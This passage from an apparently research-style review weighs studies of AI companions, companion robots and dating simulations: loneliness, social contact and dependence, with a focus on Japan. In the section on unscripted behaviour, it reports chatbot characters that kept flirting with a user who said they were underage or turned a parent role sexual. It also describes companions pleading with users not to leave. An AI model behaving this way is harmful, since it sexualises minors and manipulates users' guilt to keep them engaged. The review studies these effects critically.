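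Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Some respondents said chatbots had interfered with their lives or made them withdraw from people. These accounts deserve some weight, because people can often tell when they have stopped going out. Many others said chatbots had comforted them or made them less lonely, but neither group knows what the same months would have been like without the chatbot.

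*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, which gives a little evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, increased use did predict increased loneliness. The broad measure is more stable, so the evidence leans towards loneliness coming first, but each could increase the other. Something else, such as a bad month, could also increase both.

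Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their relationships or social health. People who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends, which parallels Koike's path. But this perception was not randomly assigned, so the cause of that finding is still uncertain.

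Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial with 981 people over four weeks and measured how much they socialized with real people. Socializing didn't differ significantly by whether participants typed or talked, or by whether the conversations were personal. But all participants had a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't have one. Other trials have mainly measured loneliness rather than contact with people.

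### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would recruit single people who are curious about AI companions but have never had one, randomly assign them to three groups, and follow them for at least a year. The first group would get a romantic companion. The second would get the same companion redesigned to help users practice conversations and encourage them to arrange a date. The third would get an equally absorbing game without romance.

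Including the game makes it possible to tell whether people withdraw from others because they have less time or less desire for relationships. If the game and romantic companion groups both saw less of their friends, the cause would probably be the hours spent playing or chatting. If only the companion group stopped dating, that would be much stronger evidence for Yamada's and Turkle's views than they have now. If people with the practice version went on more dates than those with the game, that would be the first direct support for Koike's idea.

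The researchers should count social interactions such as dates, visits, calls and refused invitations, and ask about them weekly so that participants don't have to remember a whole year. They could also repeat Koike's conversation with a stranger at the start and end of the study. A mood questionnaire would be a useful addition, but it wouldn't show whether participants were seeing other people, because someone who sees nobody may still be content.

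Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of single people normally find a partner within a year and a companion cuts this to 15%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of those offered the companion used it, the difference would shrink to 2.5 percentage points and each group would need about 3,800 people. The three-week trial of 183 people could not have detected an effect of this kind, so it is only slightly reassuring that it found none.

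Researchers can randomly choose who is offered a companion, but not who falls in love with one. Among people who already have, they could pay a randomly chosen half to stop using their companion for a month and see whether they spend more time with other people. This would be quicker and cheaper, but how people behave while missing a companion is a poor guide to how they would have lived if they had never had one.

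## Whether companions relieve loneliness, and for how long

Most trials of companions measure loneliness rather than contact with other people. Whether researchers find relief depends a good deal on when they measure it.

### A robot with human operators

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a randomized trial in and around Tokyo with people aged 65 or over who lived alone and felt lonely. They gave 36 people a small humanoid robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, while another 37 got no robot until the study was over. Sixty-eight people finished, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

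In this trial, human operators wrote most of the BOCCO emo robot's conversation. When a woman spoke to the robot, it sent her message to an operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts, so she could talk at any hour. The robot also gave quizzes and reminders to take medicine, and her family could send messages through it. On average, participants had five or six exchanges with it a day.

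Murayama and Takase measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions and runs from 20 to 80. The average score fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the robot group and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the other group. The robot group's extra improvement was an estimated 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), about the same as each person answering three of the 20 questions one step less lonely. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half of the 7 points the researchers considered meaningful when they planned the trial.

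The researchers asked for written comments, and the most common theme was emotional support. A 77-year-old who had recently lost her husband found the daily conversations encouraging. A few people said the robot had enriched their social lives, such as by giving them something to talk about with friends. But both the robot group and the control group were in touch with friends and relatives about 37 times a month before and after the study. The robot seems to have made these women less lonely without bringing them more human contact, except with its operators.

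The human operators probably contributed to the results of Murayama and Takase's trial, since participants said that having them made the conversations feel authentic. Murayama and Takase expect the results to apply to automated robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. A third group using the same robot run by software would have shown how much the operators mattered.

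SECOM, a security company, paid for the trial and helped provide the service and collect the data, but had no role in the design or analysis. Its staff handed out the final questionnaire when they picked up the robot, and some participants may have given favorable answers out of politeness. Nobody asked participants how they felt a month after the robot was gone.

Evidence on robot pets comes mostly from care homes. Murayama and Takase describe earlier trials in which Paro, a robot seal, and Sony's AIBO reduced loneliness among residents, while the humanoid robot Pepper made no significant difference. Their figure of 7 points comes from the Paro trial. They suggest that robots may help more in care homes because residents have company and a structured day. A robot seal in a shared lounge also gives residents something to talk to each other about, which it can't do for a woman living alone.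 *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that found no significant effect from robot pets, although some studies of older adults were more promising.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and his co-authors did most of the early experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In April 2023 they recruited Americans online and had each spend 15 minutes in one of five ways, including talking to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, which is now very old. Before and after, participants answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, scored here from 0 to 100.

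| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

In the paper's best-known finding, the companion reduced loneliness about as much as a person did. But that person was another paid volunteer, a stranger the participant would not meet again, so the experiment doesn't compare a companion with a friend. The groups were also too small to rule out a fairly large difference between the two. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

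Later experiments were larger and used GPT-4. In one from May 2024, with 1,381 people, the researchers gave the same model different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes, while a formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by only 2.1. A version that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. People felt more heard by Jessie than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains most of the difference in how much their loneliness fell.

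The immediate relief seems to be real, and not just a result of asking people about loneliness first, which might have made them expect to feel less lonely afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had talked to the restricted chatbot scored 36.9.

Feeling heard for 15 minutes may still be different from having someone who knows you. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so doesn't create a meaningful connection. If Epley is right, the relief from loneliness should fade after the conversation ends.

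### What is left the next day

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to Jessie, an AI companion, for 15 minutes a day for a week. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the companion, average loneliness was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. They felt less lonely after chatting on each of the seven days.

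Most of the relief had gone by the next day. Loneliness declined over the week in the companion group, but it declined at least as fast in the control group, perhaps because people found a daily check-in comforting or got used to the questions. The control group's average loneliness score fell from 37.1 on the second day to 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so people with a companion don't seem to have been any less lonely than the control group before chatting.

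The paper's claim that the companion reduced loneliness over a week is based on comparing the control group with people who had just finished a chat. That comparison fairly tests whether people feel better right after chatting. Testing whether a week of chats makes someone less lonely in general would require comparing the control group with people who were about to start a chat.

These two results can differ widely. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 50 out of 100 every evening, and talking to a companion lowers it to 44 for two hours. After three months, her life outside the chats may be unchanged, she may have drifted away from her friends, or she may be calling them more often because the companion encouraged her to.

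| What happened between chats | Day 1, before and after the chat | Day 90, before and after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 50, then 44 | 50, then 44 |
| She called friends less | 50, then 44 | 53, then 47 |
| She called friends more | 50, then 44 | 47, then 41 |

A researcher who asks her how lonely she is just before and just after a chat will find the same six-point fall in every row. She may sincerely say the companion helps even if she has drifted away from her friends, because she still feels better each time she uses it. But a six-point fall that lasts two hours lowers her average loneliness over 16 waking hours by only 0.75 points. If losing touch with friends makes her even one point lonelier all day, she is lonelier on average.

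This average may understate the value of relief that comes at the right moment. Two calmer hours could matter a great deal to someone in the state Honda described, who needs a reason to get through the night. That relief also gives the person a good reason to come back the next evening, so a company could profit from a companion whose effects never last.

### Two weeks with a stranger

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial its researchers ran with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely than those who kept a journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other two groups,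 according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

PsyPost reports that students felt less negative right after texting the chatbot, as they did after texting a person. This fits the one-week experiment, in which people felt better after every chat but started the next one about as lonely as the control group.

It also suggests why De Freitas and colleagues found a person no better than a chatbot. The strangers in their study talked for 15 minutes and had no further contact. A fellow student can ask the next day how an exam went, or suggest lunch, so the advantage of human company may take several days to appear.

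The result is less useful for someone who has no obvious stranger to text. An 82-year-old living alone can't find a partner as easily as a new university student surrounded by others who want friends. But BOCCO emo, the Japanese robot, gave her a similar kind of contact by connecting her to people who were paid to answer. In that respect, the robot is more like the fellow student than the chatbot, which may be why its users were less lonely after four weeks.

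*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found that the companion app Replika had no significant overall effect on social health. The control group played word games, which were a stronger comparison than a one-line journal because they offered much the same novelty and rewards as Replika and gave both groups something to do each day.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In longer trials, researchers have to deal with people using a chatbot more or less than asked. Fang and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People could continue beyond five minutes for as long as they liked.

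The assigned conditions made little difference to loneliness. People with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, and those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. The differences were between 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They are also hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people chatted. The expressive voice led people to chat longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so the adjustment partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

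Loneliness also fell a little among the participants as a whole. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no group without one to help rule out other causes, such as the time of year.

People who chose to chat for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their levels at the start. As in the Character.AI survey, heavier use could be a cause or an effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to a voice but not to an amount of chatting, so the random assignment doesn't settle which it is.

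Participants in this trial averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Noguchi's ten hours with Klaus were far outside this range, so the trial can't show whether such heavy use relieves loneliness or deepens it.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of the chatbot's personality more precisely. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, described feelings and experiences they did not have, and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each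 participant one version, so they could measure how the effects varied with the degree of warmth.

Warm versions of the AI improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, people assigned a warm version were no better off on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so more than a small benefit from warmth is unlikely. The trial provides weaker evidence on whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one. People in a separate trial talked to the AI only once, but comparing the two groups is also weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials.

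The warm versions also became less appealing. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Yet people assigned a warm version felt 6 points sadder, out of 100, when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking something less while wanting it more. The same pattern is found in addiction, though they note that what they saw was much milder.

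When the researchers looked at individuals, they found that about 45% came to like and want the AI more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more although they liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one additional person showed this pattern. When the warm version also came with personal conversations, there was one additional person for every 11.

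"Dependence" may be too strong a word. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the AI. People feel something similar at the end of a holiday. Sadder participants also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship later, but unlike the effect of warmth, this link does not come from random assignment. People who were already drawn to AI might score high on both.

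The results still suggest a problem for a company that chooses its companion's personality by asking people to rate a single conversation. The company would pick a fairly warm version, and the ratings would overstate how much people enjoy it three weeks later. It might never notice, because those people would keep coming back. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth and the warmest version put people off, so a company that tested for return visits would probably avoid that version, which critics find easiest to mock.

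Such trials may not reflect ordinary use, because participants don't choose their chatbot, while real users may have spent months shaping theirs. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already had AI companions talk to a plain research chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants had come to perceive it similarly to their own companions. This makes trials with unfamiliar chatbots more credible, but these participants were already used to having a relationship with an AI, and the study did not measure loneliness.

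### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10) and were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again (−0.16). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socializing.

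Few of these people used ChatGPT for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Some wrote that when they went without it, they asked other people for help, much as people once borrowed soy sauce in Fukuzawa's example. An AI might therefore make someone lonelier even if it isn't presented as a friend.

These results don't show that people with virtual partners would also feel less lonely if they gave them up. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT to rewrite emails may ask a colleague instead, but someone who loses a virtual husband may simply grieve. Participants also knew that they were taking a break from AI, and some may have made a special effort to see people. The lasting effect is encouraging because it suggests that they formed habits that continued once they could use ChatGPT again, although two weeks is a short time to test a habit.

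### How averages can hide opposite outcomes

The small effects in the longer trials could mean that the companion hardly affects anyone, or that it helps some people and harms others. If a companion made half of its users four points less lonely and the other half four points lonelier, a trial that reported only the average effect would show zero.

Studies that sort users into types make the second possibility plausible. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, nearly all of them American, and used a computer to sort them into seven groups. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions and signs of compulsive use, but were less lonely than average. "Lonely moderate users", 14%, had similar signs of compulsive use and were among the loneliest in the survey.

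Liu and colleagues describe these groups as using chatbots in similar ways, but the fulfilled users, who were less lonely, had significantly longer sessions. Across the whole sample, session length barely predicted loneliness after the researchers controlled for other factors. Emotional instability and having few friends and relatives to rely on were much better predictors.

The seven types are a rough description. The typical user fitted another group about as well as their own, by the researchers' own measure of how well the groups separate. The researchers also used traits closely related to loneliness to sort people, so some groups were bound to be lonelier than others. The fulfilled users may have been sociable before they opened the app.

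Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American users by how close they felt to their AI and what they got from it. The closest group scored 6.0 out of 7 on how far the AI made them feel connected and cared for, and the most distant group scored 2.7. The closest group was also the least lonely, which one might not expect from the Character.AI survey, where people who came for companionship were worse off. But that group contained only about 30 people (6.5% of the sample). Group membership also explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% of the variation in feeling connected, so a user can evidently feel cared for by an AI and still be lonely.

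Neither survey shows that a chatbot affected different people in opposite ways. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, similarly describes dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as effects on the population. To establish opposite effects, researchers have to compare a chatbot's effects on different kinds of participants within randomized trials.

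If a companion helps some users and harms others, changes in loneliness should vary more among people who have one than among those who don't. In the BOCCO emo trial, the standard deviation of these changes was 6.3 points with the robot and 4.7 without it. Some women may have loved the robot while others merely tolerated it, but with 34 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

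Fang and colleagues looked for such differences more directly. Among people who already socialized little, those randomly assigned to have personal conversations with ChatGPT socialized even less by the end of the month. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey of types. However, the effect was small, and the researchers tested so many combinations that some would have looked significant by chance. If the effect holds up in another trial, talking to a chatbot about one's feelings every night could be harmless for people with many friends but reduce social contact for people with very few.

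## Whether findings on scripted characters apply to generative AI

Most research on virtual intimacy in Japan concerns scripted characters, whereas an AI companion composes its lines during the conversation. Some effects seen in players of dating simulations should therefore be stronger in users of AI companions, and others weaker, depending on which product feature caused them.

### Endless content, memory and personal replies

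A *LovePlus* romance has no ending, but Konami wrote a limited number of scenes for it, so a devoted player eventually sees them again. Other dating simulations do end. Someone who plays a 30-hour game for two hours a night finishes it in 15 days, and then has to replay it, buy another or do something else. A chatbot's user never reaches that point. Some of the teenagers in Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues' *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found it hard to leave Character.AI because there was always something more to create.

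Because generative AI can produce endless content, it should strengthen any effect that depends on hours of use, such as having less time for friends. Dating simulations had little visible effect in Japan's fertility surveys, but that is less reassuring about a product that nobody can finish. More hours of use may not increase affection, however. In the British trial that varied a chatbot's warmth, people found the warm versions less engaging after a month, even though the chatbots could still produce new conversation.

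*LovePlus* stored the player's name, his timetable and the hairstyle he preferred, whereas an AI companion can recall that a user was nervous about an exam and ask how it went. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that people feel an AI gives something back when it responds to what they have just said, shares a history with them and seems to be a particular person. Rinko in *LovePlus* seemed to be a particular person, but she had little ability to respond to what a player said or build a shared history with him. In Koike's laboratory studies, mood changed more favourably in women who felt that the relationship was authentic. Memory and personal replies should make a relationship more likely to feel authentic, and so strengthen both comfort and attachment.

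Generative AI characters can also behave in ways nobody scripted. Konami's writers decided in advance how Rinko would behave, but some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had characters that abandoned their roles. One user set up a parent figure, but it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a flirting character that they were underage, and it kept flirting. We can't learn from research on scripted games how often this happens or how much harm it does.

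### Contact and agreement

Rinko and Azuma Hikari started conversations long before generative AI, but their messages followed a clock or fixed rules. A company can have an AI companion time and word its messages for each user, and can test which messages bring people back. This should strengthen the habit of returning, though perhaps only moderately, since *LovePlus* players already answered touch events wherever they were.

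A poor choice in a dating simulation can lead to an unhappy ending, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users, who can often edit replies they dislike. This should strengthen the effect Turkle worries about, in which people get used to undemanding company. One person in the 2026 study said a chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

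How chatbots affect practice for real relationships is harder to predict. Chatbot users have to find their own words, which is closer to a real conversation than picking a line from a menu. Another user in the same study said that romantic chats had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. But a chatbot that nearly always agrees gives users little practice at being turned down, while a dating simulation can provide some.

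### Fellow fans, and changes after the sale

Everyone who bought *LovePlus* met the same three girls, so players could discuss them with each other, and the players Giard studied needed friends to get through the story. A user of an AI companion often has a character nobody else has met, and some of the teenagers on Reddit couldn't imagine showing their chats to a friend. AI users should therefore get less company from each other than fans of scripted characters did, and any tendency towards isolation should be stronger. They should also spend less out of rivalry, because nobody else sees a gift to a private companion.

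Still, users form communities. Yamashita (2026) reports in *週89時間利用も……「AIキャラチャット」依存の10代たち* that the Korean character-chat app zeta passed two million cumulative users in Japan by May 2026, and that its most enthusiastic users call themselves *zeta-min*, or "zeta people". Yamashita thinks such apps suit Japanese fans because many of them already write "dream novels", stories about their own romance or friendship with a favourite character.

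Owners of companion robots depend more on the maker than owners of a *LovePlus* cartridge depend on Konami. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed owners who worried about their robots becoming obsolete, and companies that offered repairs or helped owners say goodbye to a robot they could no longer use. The maker of an AI companion can also change the character's personality. For one user in the 2026 study, getting a character back meant recovering its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Distress at losing a character is therefore likely to be stronger and more frequent with AI than with scripted characters, and the company is likely to have more power over the user.

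### Robots on loan to Japanese families

EMTECH ("Emotional Machines") was a Freie Universität Berlin project that studied bonds between people and machines in Japan from 2017 to 2024. According to CORDIS's *Emotional Machines*, the European Commission's account of the project, researchers lent three machines to families for several weeks each and interviewed the families weekly. The machines were Pepper, a humanoid robot; Romi, a small conversational robot; and Gatebox's Azuma Hikari.

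As they coped with the machines' limitations, some families stopped accepting the machine, while others increasingly treated it as human. Presumably, one person could see a clumsy reply as a fault while another took the same reply as a sign of personality.

EMTECH concluded that the machines could not understand human emotions and serve as partners as their makers had promised, and gave "undeveloped language skills" as one cause. Current AI no longer has that limit. A family that gave up on Hikari because she couldn't follow a conversation might keep using the version that runs on ChatGPT. EMTECH's conclusion about partners is therefore a poor guide to today's products, at least where poor language skills caused the failure.

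Better language may matter less than this suggests. Keiko Nishimura of Sophia University spent 13 months in Tokyo studying Pepper and the developers who wrote apps for it. In *Narrating Emotional Closeness between Humans and Machines* (Freie Universität Berlin, 2022), an EMTECH conference programme, she argues that scripted stories matter at least as much as technical ability in making Pepper an emotional character. Her argument fits *LovePlus*, whose players became attached to cartoons with a small set of lines. If she is right, fluent replies will mostly extend attachments that a good character would have inspired anyway.

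The CORDIS summary doesn't include the number of families or the share that reacted in each way. Households that borrow a robot for a few weeks also differ from single people looking for a partner, so it is unsurprising that no one came to see Pepper as a husband. The project investigated whether a bond with a machine cuts people off from others or helps them open up again, but the summary reports no clear answer.

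Elena Giannoulis, who led EMTECH, nevertheless warned in CORDIS's *Assessing social impact of emotionally intelligent machines* that "people are manipulated by emotional technologies." A machine that fails as a life partner may still affect what its owner feels or buys, so her warning matters more now that the language limit is gone.

### Robots that need help

Towards the end of the project, EMTECH's researchers became interested in machines with deliberate flaws. Michio Okada, a roboticist at Toyohashi University of Technology, calls them "weak robots". In *Weak Robots*, Okada (2023) traces the idea to taking a simple robot called Muu to a kindergarten. His team hoped that Muu would one day look after children, so they had it give instructions for a game with building blocks. The children tired of its clumsiness and began looking after it instead.

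Okada then built a rubbish bin on wheels that can't pick anything up. When he took it to a playground, a child threw in a paper bag and the bin gave a small bow. Other children went looking for litter, filled the bin and started sorting the rubbish between robots of different colours. Another robot, Talking-Bones, tells folk tales but forgets important words. If it gets stuck after saying that the grandmother went to the river, for example, the children shout that she went to do the laundry.

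CORDIS reports that weak robots seem to create a particularly strong bond. This is a stronger claim than Okada's observations support. Children helped the robots and looked pleased, but the encounters were short and there was no comparison group. Still, his robots work much like the Tamagotchi, whose owners became attached to it by caring for it.

A perfectly fluent companion might lose this source of attachment because it never needs help, but a company can easily give it an apparent need by having it say that it was lonely all day. The bin did need help, at least in the sense that it couldn't pick up litter, and the children could see when it was full. A user can't check whether a companion was lonely, and the companion can repeat the claim every day. The children also helped the bin as a group, while a companion asks one person in private.

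### Companions that give and ask for care

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, combines these two sides of a bond. Attachment theory, which began with babies and the adults who look after them, holds that people under stress seek out someone who makes them feel safe. De Freitas looks for the four usual signs of attachment in users of AI companions. Users try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it and turn to it for comfort. The fourth sign is that the companion makes them feel secure enough to go out and do other things, but he says the evidence for this is the most tentative.

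De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that other attachment objects have only some of. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't reply, and a favourite object is always available but can't understand. Friends can reply and understand, but they are sometimes unavailable or critical.

He cites studies he took part in. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Users' reactions on Reddit were sadder when Replika removed erotic roleplay than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, including a favourite game character, though less than a pet.

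The mourning result comes closest to directly comparing scripted and generative characters, and it suggests that people become more attached to generative ones. But the participants were Replika users, who may merely have liked their favourite game character. A fairer test would be to ask people who love Rinko how much they would mourn her. The result for pets also doesn't fit the word "hyper" well, since people expected to miss a pet more than their Replika, even though a pet can't discuss their day with them.

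The more original part of the argument concerns caregiving. When a companion pleads with a user not to leave, leaving means losing a source of comfort and also abandoning somebody who seems to need them. De Freitas thinks critics have overlooked how this could draw people away from others, by leading users to give the AI the care they would have given to a person. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

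De Freitas says that pets and people engage this urge to give care, but that other objects of attachment mostly don't. Japanese companies, however, were already selling products that did in the 1990s, such as the Tamagotchi. The Japanese evidence therefore supports his mechanism but weakens his claim that it is new. Unlike a Tamagotchi, though, an AI companion can appeal for care when the user says goodbye, and can mention what the user told it last week.

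His paper is theoretical, but two of its predictions are easy to test. A companion's pleas should keep people talking longer if they are already attached to it. People who feel responsible for their companion should also withdraw more from others than people who are equally attached but don't feel responsible. De Freitas's experiments on goodbyes were too short to test either prediction.

### Teenagers who couldn't stop

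Namvarpour, Brofsky and their co-authors presented their study of teenagers at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in April 2026. They searched Character.AI's Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "craving". They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts, written between January 2023 and April 2025.

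The researchers compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of life. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated at being unable to cut down. In 43 they described a strong attachment to a character, and in 24 they had lost relationships or become more isolated. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. As reasons for starting, they mentioned coping with distress (39 posts) or loneliness (24) more often than creativity (10) or boredom (8).

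These posts show what overreliance can look like, but not how common it is. The forum had more than 2.5 million members, so searching it for "addict" and "craving" will turn up descriptions of addiction. Teenagers who enjoyed the app without problems had little reason to write such a post, and those who never noticed a problem wouldn't have written one either. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who recognized their overreliance. They also studied only English posts about one app, and couldn't verify anyone's age. They let the language model infer age from context, so the paper's description of the writers as self-disclosed teenagers is a little too strong.

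The ways out are informative despite these limits. In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less once they had new friends, a partner or other things to do. For them the chatbot seems to have been a stopgap, which human company could displace. But one teenager had spent a whole summer talking to AI and regretted not getting any closer to a real romance. Another 17 posts blamed stricter filters for making the app dull, so a company's changes can end an attachment as well as cause grief. (Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after the researchers had collected these posts.)

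The 2026 study is much broader, covering 3,930 posts about several apps, but it also relies on a language model to guess who is a teenager. Its most important finding for the Japanese debate is that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. Defenders of virtual intimacy point out that fans know their characters are fictional, but that knowledge may protect people less when the character can reply.

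### Whether Japan is a special case

Even if the products were identical, Japanese users might respond to them differently. Japan became known as the "Robot Kingdom" in the 1980s for its lead in industrial robots and its apparent readiness to accept robots as companions (Sabanovic, 2014). A popular explanation for this readiness is animism, the belief that objects and natural things can have a spirit, which writers usually trace to Shinto. Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the boy robot Astro Boy, gave a Buddhist explanation, saying that in Japan "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us" (quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*). If such beliefs explain the attachments found in Japan, the findings will overstate how attached users elsewhere become.

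Some evidence suggests that attitudes toward chatbots differ by culture. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) surveyed 1,659 people in two studies. In the first, students in Canada with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those with a European background did, and were less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with one. The second compared adults in Japan, China and the United States. A greater tendency to attribute human traits to technology helped explain the cultural differences. But the East Asian students had Chinese heritage, so Shinto can't account for their answers. Participants only imagined these conversations, as PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* notes.

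Other results don't fit Japan's reputation for loving robots. In *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, Kanya (2024) found that Japanese participants were slightly more worried than Austrians about dealing with robots personally, and more uneasy about the robot they were shown. A national love of robots should have been easy to find, though this is a diploma thesis and deserves limited weight.

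The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson doubts much of what people say about Japan and robots. In *No Place for Robots* (2020), she accepts that robots have had a good image there since the 1920s, but says most Japanese people meet humanoid robots only in places such as museums, showrooms and nursing homes. She told Daniel White in an interview that robots tend to reflect the values of the state and the companies that pay for them. On this view, publicity explains much of Japan's reputation for being comfortable with robots. She added that roboticists' religious outlook did not seem to affect how they worked together.

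However, Robertson doesn't simply oppose the animist explanation. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi cites an earlier work of hers as an example of it. In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White (2022) object more generally to the fantasy of harmony, and describe actual relationships between people and robots in Japan as "far more conflicted and complex".

Animism also explains virtual romance less well than it explains robot funerals. The *LovePlus* players Galbraith studied did not think they were dealing with a mind or a soul, and neither did Kondo. The death threats against Kondo would also be surprising if Japan accepted such bonds without question. Decades of romance games and fan fiction seem to better explain why so many people in Japan were ready to try a virtual partner. People in other countries can pick up similar habits quickly once the products are available.

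Culture probably has a large effect on how many people start such relationships. The effects on people who become attached seem to depend less on culture, since English-speaking teenagers who didn't grow up in Japan also describe guilt and grief over characters. Yamada's explanation may apply least well outside Japan, because it depends on how couples and single adults live there.

### Predictions for AI companions

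Researchers could test the predictions below without waiting for a generation to grow up with chatbots. Confidence in a prediction is high where studies of AI companions or similar products also support it, and low where the Japanese evidence is limited or the products differ in an important way.

| Prediction | Japanese basis | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users will grieve when a company changes a companion's personality | Kondo turned to dolls to continue his relationship when Gatebox ended its Miku service | High | Through an update, they become no sadder than users of an ordinary app after a redesign |
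| A small minority of payers will provide most of the income from paid extras | Random draws in phone games and tips to virtual YouTubers | High | The top tenth of payers provide less than a quarter of it |
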